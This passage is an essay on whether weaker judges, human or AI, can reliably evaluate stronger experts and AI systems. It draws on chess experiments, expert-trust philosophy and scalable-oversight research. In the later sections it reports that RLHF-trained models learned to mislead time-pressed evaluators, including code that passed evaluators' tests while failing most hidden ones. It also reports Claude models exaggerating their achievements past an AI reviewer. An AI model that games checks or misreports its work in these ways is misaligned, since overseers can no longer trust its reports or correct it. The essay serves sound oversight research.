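One puzzle shows why AlphaZero's moves are hard to appreciate. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then planned to bring it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This tempts Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the king's defence, but it seems to waste a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had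 not advanced.

A player can also find the right move without fully understanding it. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a grandmaster who, before any teaching, chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. After the lesson, the grandmaster failed to find AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle based on the same concept. In other cases, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

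The grandmasters praised many of AlphaZero's ideas after seeing them, calling one a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". This is poor evidence that they could judge the moves, because they knew the moves came from a stronger player. A better test would be to mix AlphaZero's moves with plausible bad ones and see whether grandmasters could tell them apart.

### Letting the game decide

Chess players can settle some arguments about a move by playing on to see what happens. *Playing Chess With the Devil* reports that people far below master strength have beaten strong engines by choosing between several engines' suggestions, partly because they can have an engine explore each suggestion further.

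Playing on also takes little time and harms nobody. If each player has five minutes per game, thirty games take at most five hours. Replications take far longer, and an AI system may be too dangerous to try out at all.

Without results, a weaker judge has to rely on the work itself. Averaging over many small decisions could still reveal which of two AI systems is generally more competent, just as it revealed the clearest differences between chess champions. But a research project may contain hundreds of routine decisions and one unusual idea that everything depends on. A high average is only weak evidence that this idea is right, and the judge is most likely to be wrong about such ideas.

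Averages would also become less reliable if developers used them to train the AI. The champions were trying to beat their opponents, and most had retired or died before Crafty existed. An engine trained to score well on Guid and Bratko's measure would learn to copy Crafty's choices, including its mistakes, and would be penalised for finding the bishop move Kasparov played against Short.

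## Can a less skilled person choose which expert to trust?

A chess player who can't tell whether a move is good can ask someone stronger. The player then has to judge the adviser instead of the move, as most people do with doctors, lawyers and mechanics. Judging the adviser is a form of process-focused evaluation, because it relies on what the player knows about the adviser.

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether an ordinary person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no useful opinion about the subject and no time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice can have a good reason to believe one expert rather than the other.

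### What a novice can go by

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice, because many of their premises are claims that only an expert can check. But a novice can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves most unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can also reply quickly and smoothly.

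The agreement of other experts matters only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert who is right about 75% of yes-or-no questions says that a claim is true. The expert is three times as likely to say this if the claim is true as if it is false, so a novice who started with even odds should now think the claim is 75% likely. If another expert agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by

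P(other expert agrees | claim is true) / P(other expert agrees | claim is false),

where both probabilities assume that the original expert has already endorsed the claim. If the other expert is equally good and judged the question independently, this ratio is also 3, and the claim becomes 90% likely. If the other expert repeats whatever the original expert says, both probabilities are 1 and the claim stays at 75%. A thousand loyal followers of a guru therefore add nothing to the guru's own opinion.

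David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. If followers chose their leader carefully, their choice would be evidence that the leader is reliable, so their copied opinions could add some evidence. But a novice would need to know how the followers chose.

Credentials are one form of agreement among experts. A degree shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's training, so it is only as informative as those experts' judgement.

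Bias is often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results, since the companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, but it is still a good reason to ask who funded a study. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to notice, because every expert the novice could consult may have it.

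Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers without expertise, because an answer that only an expert can work out today may be obvious to everyone later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

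### What is left when nobody can check the experts?

Experts have no track record on questions whose answers nobody can ever check, and their agreement and credentials are much weaker evidence on those questions. Goldman argues that once novices have verified a few experts by their results, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Without any verified experts, a field's credentials may show only that its members agree with one another.

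A novice can still look for conflicts of interest and compare how well the experts answer objections, but neither is strong evidence. Two advisers may have the same interests, especially if they are AI systems that the same company trained in the same way. A developer can also train a system to answer objections well whether or not its conclusions are true.

The novice could instead rely on the experts' record on similar questions that people can check. This is reasonable when an expert uses the same methods on the questions people can't check and has no reason to mislead. It is much riskier with a dishonest adviser, who can answer the checkable questions correctly and lie about the others.

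Goldman calls the overall result "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". His argument concerns what a novice could reasonably believe, not whether people use such evidence well. Chess is a good place to test whether they do, because ratings give every player a public track record.

### Good advice that chess players ignored

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. Each player evaluated 20 positions from real games, in two rounds of ten. For each position, they chose whether White or Black had the advantage and whether it was large or slight. Chess engines supplied the correct answers.

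The players had eight minutes to evaluate ten positions. They then saw an adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise their own. In one round the adviser was an International Master, rated 2335, who was right 75% of the time. In the other the adviser was an unrated casual player who was right only 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing. About half of the players knew which adviser they had in each round. The others knew only that the two were equally likely. Players earned $10 in vouchers if one of their answers, picked at random, was correct.

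Bouacida and colleagues divided the participants into two halves by rating to test whether good advice would help weaker players catch up. With the master's advice, the weaker half improved from 32.9% correct to 42.5%, and the stronger half from 41.2% to 50.8%. Both gained 9.6 percentage points, so the gap stayed the same. The experiment was large enough to detect a big change in the gap but could have missed a small one.

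If the players had known how often they and the advisers were right, and had followed the advice whenever doing so helped on average, the weaker half would have gained a further 30.0 points and the stronger half a further 22.0, bringing both to about 73%. Bouacida and colleagues had not planned this calculation, because they had not expected players to ignore so much of the advice.

The table shows how often players who had originally disagreed with the adviser switched to the adviser's answer.

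| What the player knew | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was the master | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| The adviser was the casual player | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| The adviser could be either | 27.3% | 15.3% |

When players knew an adviser's track record, they followed the master about three to four times as often as they followed the casual player, but they still rejected most of the master's corrections. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know who the adviser was.

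This is less surprising given that the players saw only the adviser's answers, without any reasons. The obvious test was to compare those answers with their own, but that comparison is less informative when one's own answers are worse. Among players who later learned who their adviser was, the weaker half had originally agreed with the master on 33.5% of positions and with the casual player on 27.8%, a difference of about half an answer over ten positions. The stronger half had agreed with the master on 41.8% and with the casual player on 26.8%, which is a better clue but still a weak one.

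When they knew that the master disagreed with them, the weaker players kept their original answer less often than the stronger players did (46.8% of the time, compared with 52.5%). The weaker players lost more by ignoring advice mainly because the answers they kept were worse. In another 12.3% of cases, they moved towards the master's answer without adopting it. Such a compromise can be sensible when estimating a quantity, but here it could be right only if the master was wrong.

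The players had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. People who ask for advice before answering might use it better. Bouacida and colleagues also cite mixed results for advice from AI. AI advice has helped less able workers catch up in routine tasks such as customer support, but radiologists often failed to make the best use of uncertain advice. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs, it helped the strong performers and hurt the weak ones.

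### The flawed evaluator

The psychologist David Dunning argues in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011) that people have trouble recognising expertise because judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it. For instance, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write incorrect sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them. The same ignorance should make it hard for them to recognise a better sentence by somebody else.

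Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested this with a 20-question grammar test taken by 84 students. Several weeks later, they invited back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter. Each of them received five other students' tests and estimated how many answers were right on each.

The correlation between students' estimates of others' scores and the real scores averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The weak students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with about 1.8 for the strong students. So the weak students were considerably worse at judging others, though they still had some idea of who had done well.

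The students then looked at their own tests again. The weak students had scored better than about 10% of the class but had first guessed that they had beaten 61%. They did not lower their estimates after reading five tests that covered the full range of scores, so seeing better work did not teach them that it was better than their own. The strong students raised their estimates, apparently because they had assumed that everybody else found the test equally easy.

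Other experiments suggest that people can't sense what they have missed. In one that Dunning describes, psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies and rated how well they had done. The researchers had varied the number of flaws in the studies, but the students' ratings did not reflect how many they had missed. When they learned what they had missed, they thought less of their own skills in research methods, except for the skills they used in their own research. A reviewer who finds three flaws in a paper may likewise feel equally thorough whether it contains three or ten.

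*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) extends the argument to organisations. Most people who assess experts have gaps in their own knowledge, so they often fail to recognise the best experts and advice. Voting doesn't help when only a few people can see which idea is best.

The argument that less skilled people can't recognize better work is convincing for grammar, but it assumes that judging work takes the same skill as doing it. That isn't true of chess results or machine-checked proofs. The weak students in the grammar experiment could have marked the tests almost as well as the strong students if they had been given an answer key.

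### Is the Dunning–Kruger effect real?

Dunning and Kruger's best-known claim is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Some statisticians and psychologists think the usual way of measuring this effect exaggerates it. As Scientific American points out, people in the bottom quarter of a class beat only 12.5% of the class on average, so they have far more room to guess too high than too low.

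On the grammar test, students guessed on average that they had beaten 68% of the class. If every student had given that answer, the bottom group would have overestimated itself by 58 percentage points and the top group would have underestimated itself by 21. The actual errors were 51 and 19 points, so most of the pattern would appear even if weak and strong students knew equally little about how they compared with others, as long as most of them were optimistic.

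Critics also argue that some people are in the bottom group because they had a bad day, so their self-estimates may reflect their ability better than their scores do. Dunning replies that correcting for unreliable test scores makes very little difference. He adds that calling the pattern a statistical effect doesn't explain why people's estimates are so loosely related to their performance.

Another criticism is that the pattern depends on how hard the task seems. In a 2006 study, Burson, Larrick and Klayman found that people rated themselves lower on difficult tasks, which made weak performers' self-ratings more accurate and strong performers' less accurate. Dunning objects that the study mostly used trivia questions, where people often know that they don't know the answer. His objection is fair, but it also limits his own claim to tasks where a wrong answer feels right.

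These criticisms mostly concern how people rate themselves. They weaken the experiment in which students marked one another's tests much less, because it compared the marks directly with real scores. That experiment matters more for judging experts, but it was small, with 36 students who each marked only five tests.

### Overconfidence among rated players

Chess avoids some of these problems because players know their ratings and don't have to guess where they stand in a group. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. They said, on average, that their true strength was 89 Elo points above their rating. By the Elo formula, a player who was underrated by that much would score about 63%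 against an accurately rated opponent with the same rating.

Low-rated chess players overestimated themselves the most, while top-rated players were accurate. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60% of the players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high. Some could have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve.

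Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) found that stronger chess players predicted their tournament results better than weaker ones. The weaker players may have been hopeful rather than unable to see their weaknesses. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, studied players who knew how they compared with others, and found that the less skilled ones still predicted unrealistically good results.

Overconfidence of this size can't explain why players in Lebanon rejected the master's advice. The rated players there had an average rating of 1490, 845 points below the master's. A player who overestimated that rating by 89 points would still expect to score only about 1% against the master. The players must have known that the master was much better, so they probably had some other reason, such as attachment to an answer they had already worked out.

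People who know a little may be especially hard to advise. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning in which complete beginners became overconfident only after a little experience. Many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager, though few people would argue with a heart surgeon about where to cut.

### Deception Chess

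The Lebanese players' adviser was trying to help them. In 2023, contributors to the online forum LessWrong began testing what happens when some advisers lie, using a game they called Deception Chess. They meant it to model people who ask AI systems for help with AI safety without knowing which systems are honest.

A weak chess player faces a computer opponent that should normally win. Three stronger players give advice in a group chat. One wants the weak player to win and the other two want the weak player to lose, but the weak player doesn't know who is who. The advisers can't use a chess engine.

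In the first game, the weak player was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers up to about 1600. The weak player won. The dishonest advisers had suggested mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust, and the computer later made several mistakes. One dishonest adviser also talked the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser had wrongly recommended.

Yet the winning player had not worked out whom to trust, and at the end thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. Good advice that looks bad is also hard to accept from someone who may be lying. The honest adviser had suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found the idea suspicious and the player chose another move.

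In the second game, the weak player was new to chess and the advisers had online ratings of about 1900. The player lost, making the decisive mistake when time was running short. A dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook, and the player did so at once, although the honest adviser called it a horrible blunder. The computer took the player's queen on the next move.

Afterwards, the losing player said they had been sure this adviser was lying. They had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar, but when they learned there were two, they identified the other with 90% confidence. The player who trusted the wrong adviser won and the one who identified both liars lost, so the game results are a poor measure of whether a novice can recognise an honest expert.

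The organiser later wrote that they had never got beyond these two games, which is too few to estimate how often the liars would succeed. The games also differed in several ways. The beginner faced a larger skill gap, had trouble with chess notation and was short of time, and any of these could have caused the loss. Some readers thought the confusion about notation spoiled the test. Others replied that people who ask an AI for help will also make basic mistakes, and that a good adviser should prevent them.

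The skill gap seemed to change the discussion, because the beginner could not follow more than a move or two ahead and the advisers had to argue from general principles. The honest adviser found these arguments harder to win, since a liar can usually find a sensible-sounding principle that supports a bad move. *AI debate*, an offshoot of the project, invited readers to test themselves on written arguments about two chess positions.

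### When advice helps a weaker judge

A short track record can be enough to identify the better adviser when advisers differ greatly in skill. Suppose the players in Lebanon had learned the correct answers to five of the positions. If the two advisers' mistakes were independent, the master would have got more of the five right than the casual player about 97% of the time. The players would have learned more about the advisers from those five checked answers than they did from ten unchecked ones. But if one adviser was right 75% of the time and the other 65%, the players would need about 110 checked answers to have a 95% chance of picking the better one.

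The judge also has to be willing to follow advice that looks wrong. Advice can improve the judge's answer only by changing it, and a judge who accepts only what already seems right will reject many of the best suggestions. Someone who is right a third of the time should usually copy an honest adviser who is right three quarters of the time, even without understanding the adviser's reasons.

Relying on an adviser's record is dangerous if the adviser may be dishonest, because a good record shows ability and past behaviour, not what the adviser will do when the stakes are higher. The judge then needs some way to test the particular claim. In Deception Chess, one reader suggested having the advisers play the position out against each other and copying the winner, since even a liar could win only by playing good moves. The organiser did not allow this, because nobody can first test a plan for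 controlling a powerful AI at a safe distance.

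## How well do weaker models and non-experts judge stronger AI?

If the human records are a guide, judges who are less skilled than an AI should catch fewer of its mistakes as it improves, because a better AI makes fewer obvious ones. A critic should help, but judges will probably fail to use some of its advice, as the chess players in Lebanon did. Checking results should work better than reading the work, as it did for psychology findings. Training an AI for a judge's approval should make its mistakes harder to catch, much as reviewers' requests made Schön's forgeries more convincing.

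Researchers have tested all of these predictions on AI, mostly with questions that have known answers and that human experts can usually solve. So in most experiments where one model judges another, both models are below the level of the best human experts, and calling the generator "stronger" means only that it is stronger than its judge.

### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fifteen language models both to generate solutions and to judge them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and fourteen openly available models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. (The "8B" in a name such as Llama-3.1-8B means 8 billion parameters.) The models answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each judge saw a question and a full solution, but not the correct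 answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Most judges recognised correct answers reliably, and slightly more so when the answers came from stronger models, but they were much worse at detecting stronger models' wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison covered only problems that every model generating answers had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes were not simply on harder problems.

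This makes judging least useful for the best generators. Suppose the weak generator gets 50% of its answers wrong, the strong one gets 20% wrong, and the judge accepts every correct answer. By the formula used earlier for flawed papers, judging would cut those shares to 24% and 17% respectively. Zhou and colleagues' results show the same pattern on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

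Zhou and colleagues think the explanation is surface errors, such as contradictions within a solution, which a judge can notice without knowing how to solve the problem. When a strong generator overlooks a case early on, it tends to carry the mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, so nothing looks out of place. They used another model to label the solutions, and it found surface errors less often as the generators improved.

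Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, as one commenter had suggested to Wentworth. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39% of their explanations contained a mistake in their own solution. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but their accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a strong model generated the answers, replacing a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o made little difference.

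A strong model's explanations can also make its wrong answers more believable. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked three small commercial models to judge answers from seven other models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They measured how well the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the explanations, giving equal weight to both kinds of answer. The judges' scores tended to be among the lowest for the most accurate of the seven models, mainly because the judges had more trouble with those models' wrong answers.

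Judges also have trouble with errors they would make themselves, so asking a model to check its own work is a poor substitute for asking another model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged the same wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the others', with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. If a judge accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.3 means it accepts about 50% of its own, and 8.5 means it accepts nearly 80%.

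### Reviewers that follow the answer they are shown

The judges in these experiments only gave verdicts, but a reviewer often has to correct the work too. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested correction with 48 pairs of open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. One model answered a question. The other read the answer, with a warning that it might be wrong, and either kept or corrected it.

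When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, the final answers were significantly worse than the stronger model's own in 22 of the 48 pairs and better in only 8. On average, review lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The significant losses were more common when the skill gap was large, occurring in 10 of the 13 pairs with a gap of at least 14 points and in 12 of the other 35. Accuracy can only fall in this setup if the reviewer changes right answers to wrong ones.

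Yet the weaker reviewers also accepted many answers they should have corrected. Zhang and Shrestha found that when the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's answers to questions that only the weaker model could answer correctly by itself, the final answer was right only 17% of the time. Even when the stronger model was the reviewer, the final answer was right on only 40% of the questions that only the stronger model could answer correctly by itself.

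In one example, the question depended on how many primes there are up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 11 when working alone. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it wrote that the list should go up to 31, but then copied Llama's list and also answered 10.

These models saw another model's answer first and mostly followed it, while the chess players in Lebanon made the opposite mistake and mostly kept the answers they had chosen before seeing any advice. Both results suggest that the order matters, and that a judge should work out an answer independently before comparing it with the one being judged.

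Zhang and Shrestha had two models answer separately and a selector choose between their answers. The chosen answers were 2.7 points more accurate than reviews by the weaker model and about one point more accurate than the stronger model alone. A perfect selector would have gained 7.5 points on average, so most of what the weaker model could have contributed went unused. The models were small and answered without extended reasoning, so more capable reviewers might be less easily swayed.

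### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

One proposal for scalable oversight is debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. An opposing AI can point out flaws the judge would have missed, as Leike's bug-finding AI can.

Early results with human judges were encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or people working unaided. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, which raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to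 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%.

These debaters could quote passages that the judge had not seen. Some of the benefit therefore came from supplying missing evidence, which a judge of a proof or a program may already have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser in every task when the researchers assigned the adviser a right or wrong answer at random. But this is a weak comparison, because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The advantage was also smaller when judges could see all the evidence.

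*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. A strong model chose its own answer and argued for it, so no model had to defend a position it had judged false. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The judge was a weaker model that saw the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

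The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers.

| Task | Generator and critic (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
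| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The critic helped greatly in three cases and not at all in the other two. In those three cases, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic helped despite a large skill gap, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself. With simpler instructions to the judge, however, the first gain in the table fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

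Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks its claims. Where critics did not help, they were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict as a judge without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself at least 67% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 31% or less, and the model tended to summarise what the critic had said instead.

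These conditions are plausible, but five pairs of models are too few to establish them. The critic helped the most capable pairs, so the result may partly reflect general ability. And no one tried to mislead the judge, whereas Deception Chess included dishonest advisers who did.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so for this purpose a single independent critique is nearly as good as a full debate and cheaper to run. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate did better than the other methods at the same skill gap, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

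### Can a strong model learn from a weaker teacher?

A judge might not need to be right about every answer if the stronger model can learn the task from imperfect guidance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training strong models on answers from weaker ones. In one experiment, a small model learned from 50,000 chess puzzles and then suggested moves for another 50,000. The researchers trained a larger model on those moves, including the mistakes, and tested it on 5,000 new puzzles.

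The usual measure of success is the share of the skill gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score),

where the last score comes from training the same student on correct answers. A student that only copied its teacher would recover 0%, and one that learned as much as it would have from correct answers would recover 100%.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks, but rarely more than 20% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. On chess puzzles, students recovered much of the gap when it was small but less when it was large, which is a worrying sign for people supervising an AI far more skilled than themselves.

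Later methods do better by discarding answers the teacher probably got wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small program to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct. In one chess experiment, the teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. A student trained on the answers the program rated most trustworthy solved 44.1%, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of official solutions. Most of this advantage came from the program's choice of puzzles. When the researchers replaced the few wrong moves in the selected answers with the official ones, the student still solved 43.6%.

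Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that their students recovered between 76% and 110% of the possible improvement on chess puzzles. But they measure improvement from the student's score before training, which was zero, rather than from the teacher's score. In one case with a better teacher, the teacher solved 28.5% of the puzzles, its student solved 41.5%, and the same student trained on official solutions solved 54.5%. The student therefore recovered 76% of the possible improvement by their measure, but 50% by the formula above.

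The filter also has to learn from examples with correct answers. These can come from a different set of questions, as when a filter trained on one set of mathematics problems worked on another. It worked less well when the form of the answers changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess moves. The method can therefore make use of known answers on new questions, but it still needs some known answers to learn from. The largest student had only 14 billion parameters, and none of these experiments involved training a model to surpass human experts.

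### When human approval rises but accuracy doesn't

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from another program that predicts people's ratings. This training pushes the model towards responses that please its raters.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with 45 paid evaluators. Thirty-five judged answers to questions about long passages and had three minutes for each answer. The other ten were engineering or computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether the model had given an answer before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

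| Task and training reward | Change in evaluators' approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

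The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained model's work as before, or slightly more, so they had not become careless. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

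A skill gap can't explain these results. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the correct answers about the passages came from people who had read them without a time limit. An average passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read at a normal pace, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The experiment shows that optimisation pressure can mislead a capable judge who is short of time. More time might have prevented many of the mistakes.

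The reward for programs was also a crude substitute for human approval, though it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding the wrong thing, not from reinforcement learning in general.

Newer studies had similar results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but several kinds of misleading statement also became more common. Zhu and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems at different stages of its training. They looked at wrong answers that judges had accepted when shown only the answer. When judges could also read the explanation, they caught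 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences and 60% afterwards.

The judges in that comparison were AI models. To see whether people behave similarly, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also read the explanation. The difference, about four judgements out of 152, is too small to show that explanations did harm. But there was no sign that explanations helped students who could already work out the answers themselves.

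Reports from people who use AI for research are less exact but concern much stronger models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large projects whose results were hard to check. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, and a separate AI reviewer sometimes accepted their claims, even when instructed to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers did reasonably well on simpler cases. This is one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, so it doesn't show how often reviewers fail.

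### What automatic tests miss in AI code

Software seems to avoid the problem of unreliable judges, because a computer can run a program and test the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI proposes a change to a project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change solves the problem.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not tell them who had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so experts' judgments of code vary almost as much as conference reviewers' judgments of papers.

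After allowing for this inconsistency, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not properly solve the original problem. The tests checked for a particular result and did not measure how easy the code would be to maintain.

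Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, so a different valid solution may fail. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found acceptable work for only one.

The maintainers were experts in the projects they reviewed, so this is not a case of weak judges assessing stronger work. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their code after comments. Newer models that could do the same might satisfy the maintainers far more often. But a judge who could not read the code would have had to rely on the test results, and would have accepted twice as many changes as the experts thought acceptable.

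### Judging chess commentary

Chess lets researchers check a model's explanations as well as its answers, because an engine can evaluate moves and simple software can confirm where the pieces are. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked six language models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. They split each commentary into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop", and had GPT-5.4 check them with an engine and other chess tools. When GPT-5.4 wrote commentary without such tools, 22% of its checkable claims were wrong.

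Hebbar and colleagues compared this method with an existing AI judge that gives each commentary an overall score. Of the 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, the existing judge rated 39.8% as highly relevant and 25.0% as highly complete. A false comment can be about the right subject, so these scores don't directly measure truth, and a student who used them to choose a teacher would learn many false claims.

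A smaller test measured more directly how often a judge catches false claims. Four strong amateur players agreed, with high confidence, that 29 claims were false. GPT-5.4 missed 48% of them when it judged from its own knowledge and 21% when it could use the chess tools. The difference is eight claims, and both the commentators and this judge were below expert level at chess, but it is still a clear example of the same judge doing better when it can check the board.

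Without an engine, the models also had trouble telling good moves from bad ones. Of 265 moves, 41 were serious mistakes. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but its reported score implies that only five of these were serious mistakes. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about six of the mistakes. With the tools, it criticised 43 moves, including all 41 mistakes.

GPT-5.4's commentaries covered about 44% of the ideas that expert annotators had considered important, whether or not it had tools that gave it the answer. Some other models did better with the tools, including Claude Opus 4.7, which went from 45% to 58%, but none covered more than 61%. A judge who checks every stated fact can still approve an explanation that leaves out the main point. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test similarly overlooked information missing from psychology papers.

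## How does reviewing AI work differ from reviewing human work?

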